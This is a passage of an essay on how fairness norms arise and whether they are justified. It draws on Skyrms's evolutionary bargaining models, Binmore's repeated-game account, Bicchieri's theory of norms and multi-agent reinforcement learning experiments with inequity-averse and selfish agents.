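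In later models, the sorting arises by itself. Levy's *Evolutionary Models and the Normative Significance of Stability* describes one by Skyrms and Alexander in which players on a square grid bargain with their neighbours and then copy the most successful one. Almost every starting population ends up dividing the cake equally. Copying makes neighbours alike, so nobody has to set e, but the modeller still chooses the grid and the copying rule. *Explaining the social contract* proposes making such choices less arbitrary by simulating the kinds of population that human ancestors lived in.

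Skyrms's assumption that players tend to meet their own kind is less circular than a penalty for unequal rewards, which already specifies the result it is supposed to explain. Such meetings favour whichever strategy does best against itself. In dividing a cake, that strategy is to demand half, because two players who do so use the whole cake without conflict. Someone could accept the assumption without already believing that evolution favours fairness.

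### Binmore on fairness without a taste for it

The economist Ken Binmore also derives fairness from self-interest, but in repeated games. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he treats a fairness norm as a way of choosing among equilibria, so people can follow it without a fairness term in their utilities.

The argument relies on the folk theorem, which Binmore discusses in *Kitcher on Natural Morality* (2012). Roughly, if patient players expect to keep meeting, they can sustain any feasible division of the benefits that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, because a player who departs from it loses the others' cooperation.

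In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players could cooperate in every round and get 3 each. They could also alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only the first player defects, and average about 4 and 1.5. If any departure leads to permanent mutual defection, both patterns are equilibria at a discount factor above about 0.85. (The example is not Binmore's.) Self-interest explains why the players would keep to either pattern, but not why they would choose the equal one.

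Binmore proposes that people choose by imagining a bargain in which they don't know which position they will occupy, a version of what Rawls called the original position. He suggests that this way of choosing grew out of food sharing, where hunters agree to share before they know who will be lucky.

Not knowing one's position doesn't by itself favour equality. If two people care only about how much cake they expect to get, and each is equally likely to get either share, every way of dividing the whole cake gives them half on average. Binmore answers that no outside authority enforces the bargain. Whoever ends up with the smaller share could demand to bargain again, so only agreements that people still accept once they know their positions will last.

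Binmore therefore explains stable fair behaviour without inequity aversion or social value orientation, a view that was also behind his dispute with Fehr and Schmidt over experimental data. However, his explanation relies on a speculative history of how people came to imagine themselves in one another's positions.

Experiments with learning agents could test part of Binmore's account. Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents sustained cooperation without a fairness term, but agents from different pairs had no shared way of choosing among forms of cooperation. On his account, a shared culture would supply one. An experiment could let selfish learners meet many partners over a long period and record whether they come to use the same standard in unfamiliar games.

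### Preferences and norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes wanting a fair outcome from following a norm of fairness. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, and they must believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, perhaps with penalties if they don't.

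An inequity-averse player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has a fixed preference, and its best move depends on the other player's move only because that move affects the payoffs. With a high enough β, it does best to match the other player's move, which can make it look like someone following a norm.

The dictator game separates dislike of inequality from norm following, because the recipient makes no choice and other dictators' decisions don't affect the payoffs. A dictator who dislikes inequality has the same reason to share whatever other dictators do, but one who follows a norm may stop sharing after learning that most people keep the money. In 2009 Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told some dictators what others had done and some what others thought people should do. When the two conflicted, dictators tended to follow what others had done.

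By this standard, inequity-averse agents have a preference rather than a norm. In Hughes and colleagues' version of the dictator game, the agents shared their apples because unequal rewards reduced their own reward. They did not need to learn whether agents in other games shared, or whether anyone thought they should.

The selfish learners that shared Harvest with one envious agent are a less clear case. Skyrms (2017), in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, defines norms as "conventions that are backed by sanctions". These learners restrained themselves because of fines, but an agent can avoid a fine just by predicting when it will lose 50 points, without any idea that others think it ought to hold back. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents came closer to Bicchieri's account, because they learned what their group disapproved of from which agents it punished, but the designers had rewarded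 them for punishing in line with the group.

### Whether a fairness norm's origin can justify it

Even if selfish learners developed a fairness norm from the given payoffs, it would not follow that anyone ought to obey it. In a Tanner lecture, Skyrms said that evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do".

In Skyrms's model, the same players, payoffs and evolutionary process can lead either to equal division or to the mixture of greedy and modest players. If a way of dividing the cake were justified because it arose from given payoffs, both outcomes would be justified, including the mixture, which wastes a third of the cake.

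Alexander considers the related objection that evolutionary explanations of norms assume values without acknowledging them. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the models openly assume one value, that agents should pursue their own interests as well as they can. This value supports fairness only where fairness is already common, because it gives players a reason to demand half when most others do, but two-thirds when most others are modest.

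Contractarians have a better answer, because they don't rely on a norm's history. As Skyrms describes it, the question in traditional contract theory is what rational, reasonable people would have agreed to if they were setting up an ideal contract. A norm could pass this test even if a designer had written it.

Mohamed and colleagues' results for Cleanup show how such a test might work. The poorest agent earned 5 in groups of selfish learners, 96 in inequity-averse groups, and 0 in the benevolent groups that collected the most apples. If each agent could refuse any arrangement that left it worse off than selfish learning did, the poorest agent could accept inequity aversion but would reject benevolence.

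An agreement based on mutual advantage may give little protection to those who have nothing to offer. In Güth and Napel's model, for example, two players split the money equally and left nothing for a powerless third player. Peter Vanderschraaf defends an account of justice as mutual advantage, and in *Reply to critics* (2021) he also discusses whether that account can accommodate groups with deeply different values.

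According to Rebus Community's *Evolutionary Ethics*, moral naturalists hold that moral facts exist and that we can describe them in natural terms. A simple utilitarian version of this view might equate goodness with happiness. A fairness norm would then be justified if it made people happier, whether it came from evolution, learning or a designer. Naturalism makes evidence about payoffs relevant only once someone has defended a claim about which natural facts matter morally.

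Binmore takes a more modest naturalist view, treating fairness norms as products of a society's history and offering no standard outside all societies for ranking them. Someone who accepts this view can explain why a group divides things equally and describe what would happen if it stopped, but can't say that the norm would bind a group that had settled on a different one.

Evolutionary models can still help people decide which norms to adopt, because they provide information about which norms are stable. Levy suggests treating stability either as one advantage to weigh against others or as a limit on what we may demand, since people can't have a duty to maintain an arrangement that is impossible to maintain. The same reasoning applies to designed rewards. Agents with the guilt term are easy to exploit, which is a reason not to rely on that term when selfish agents can join the group, even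 if the division it favours is fair.
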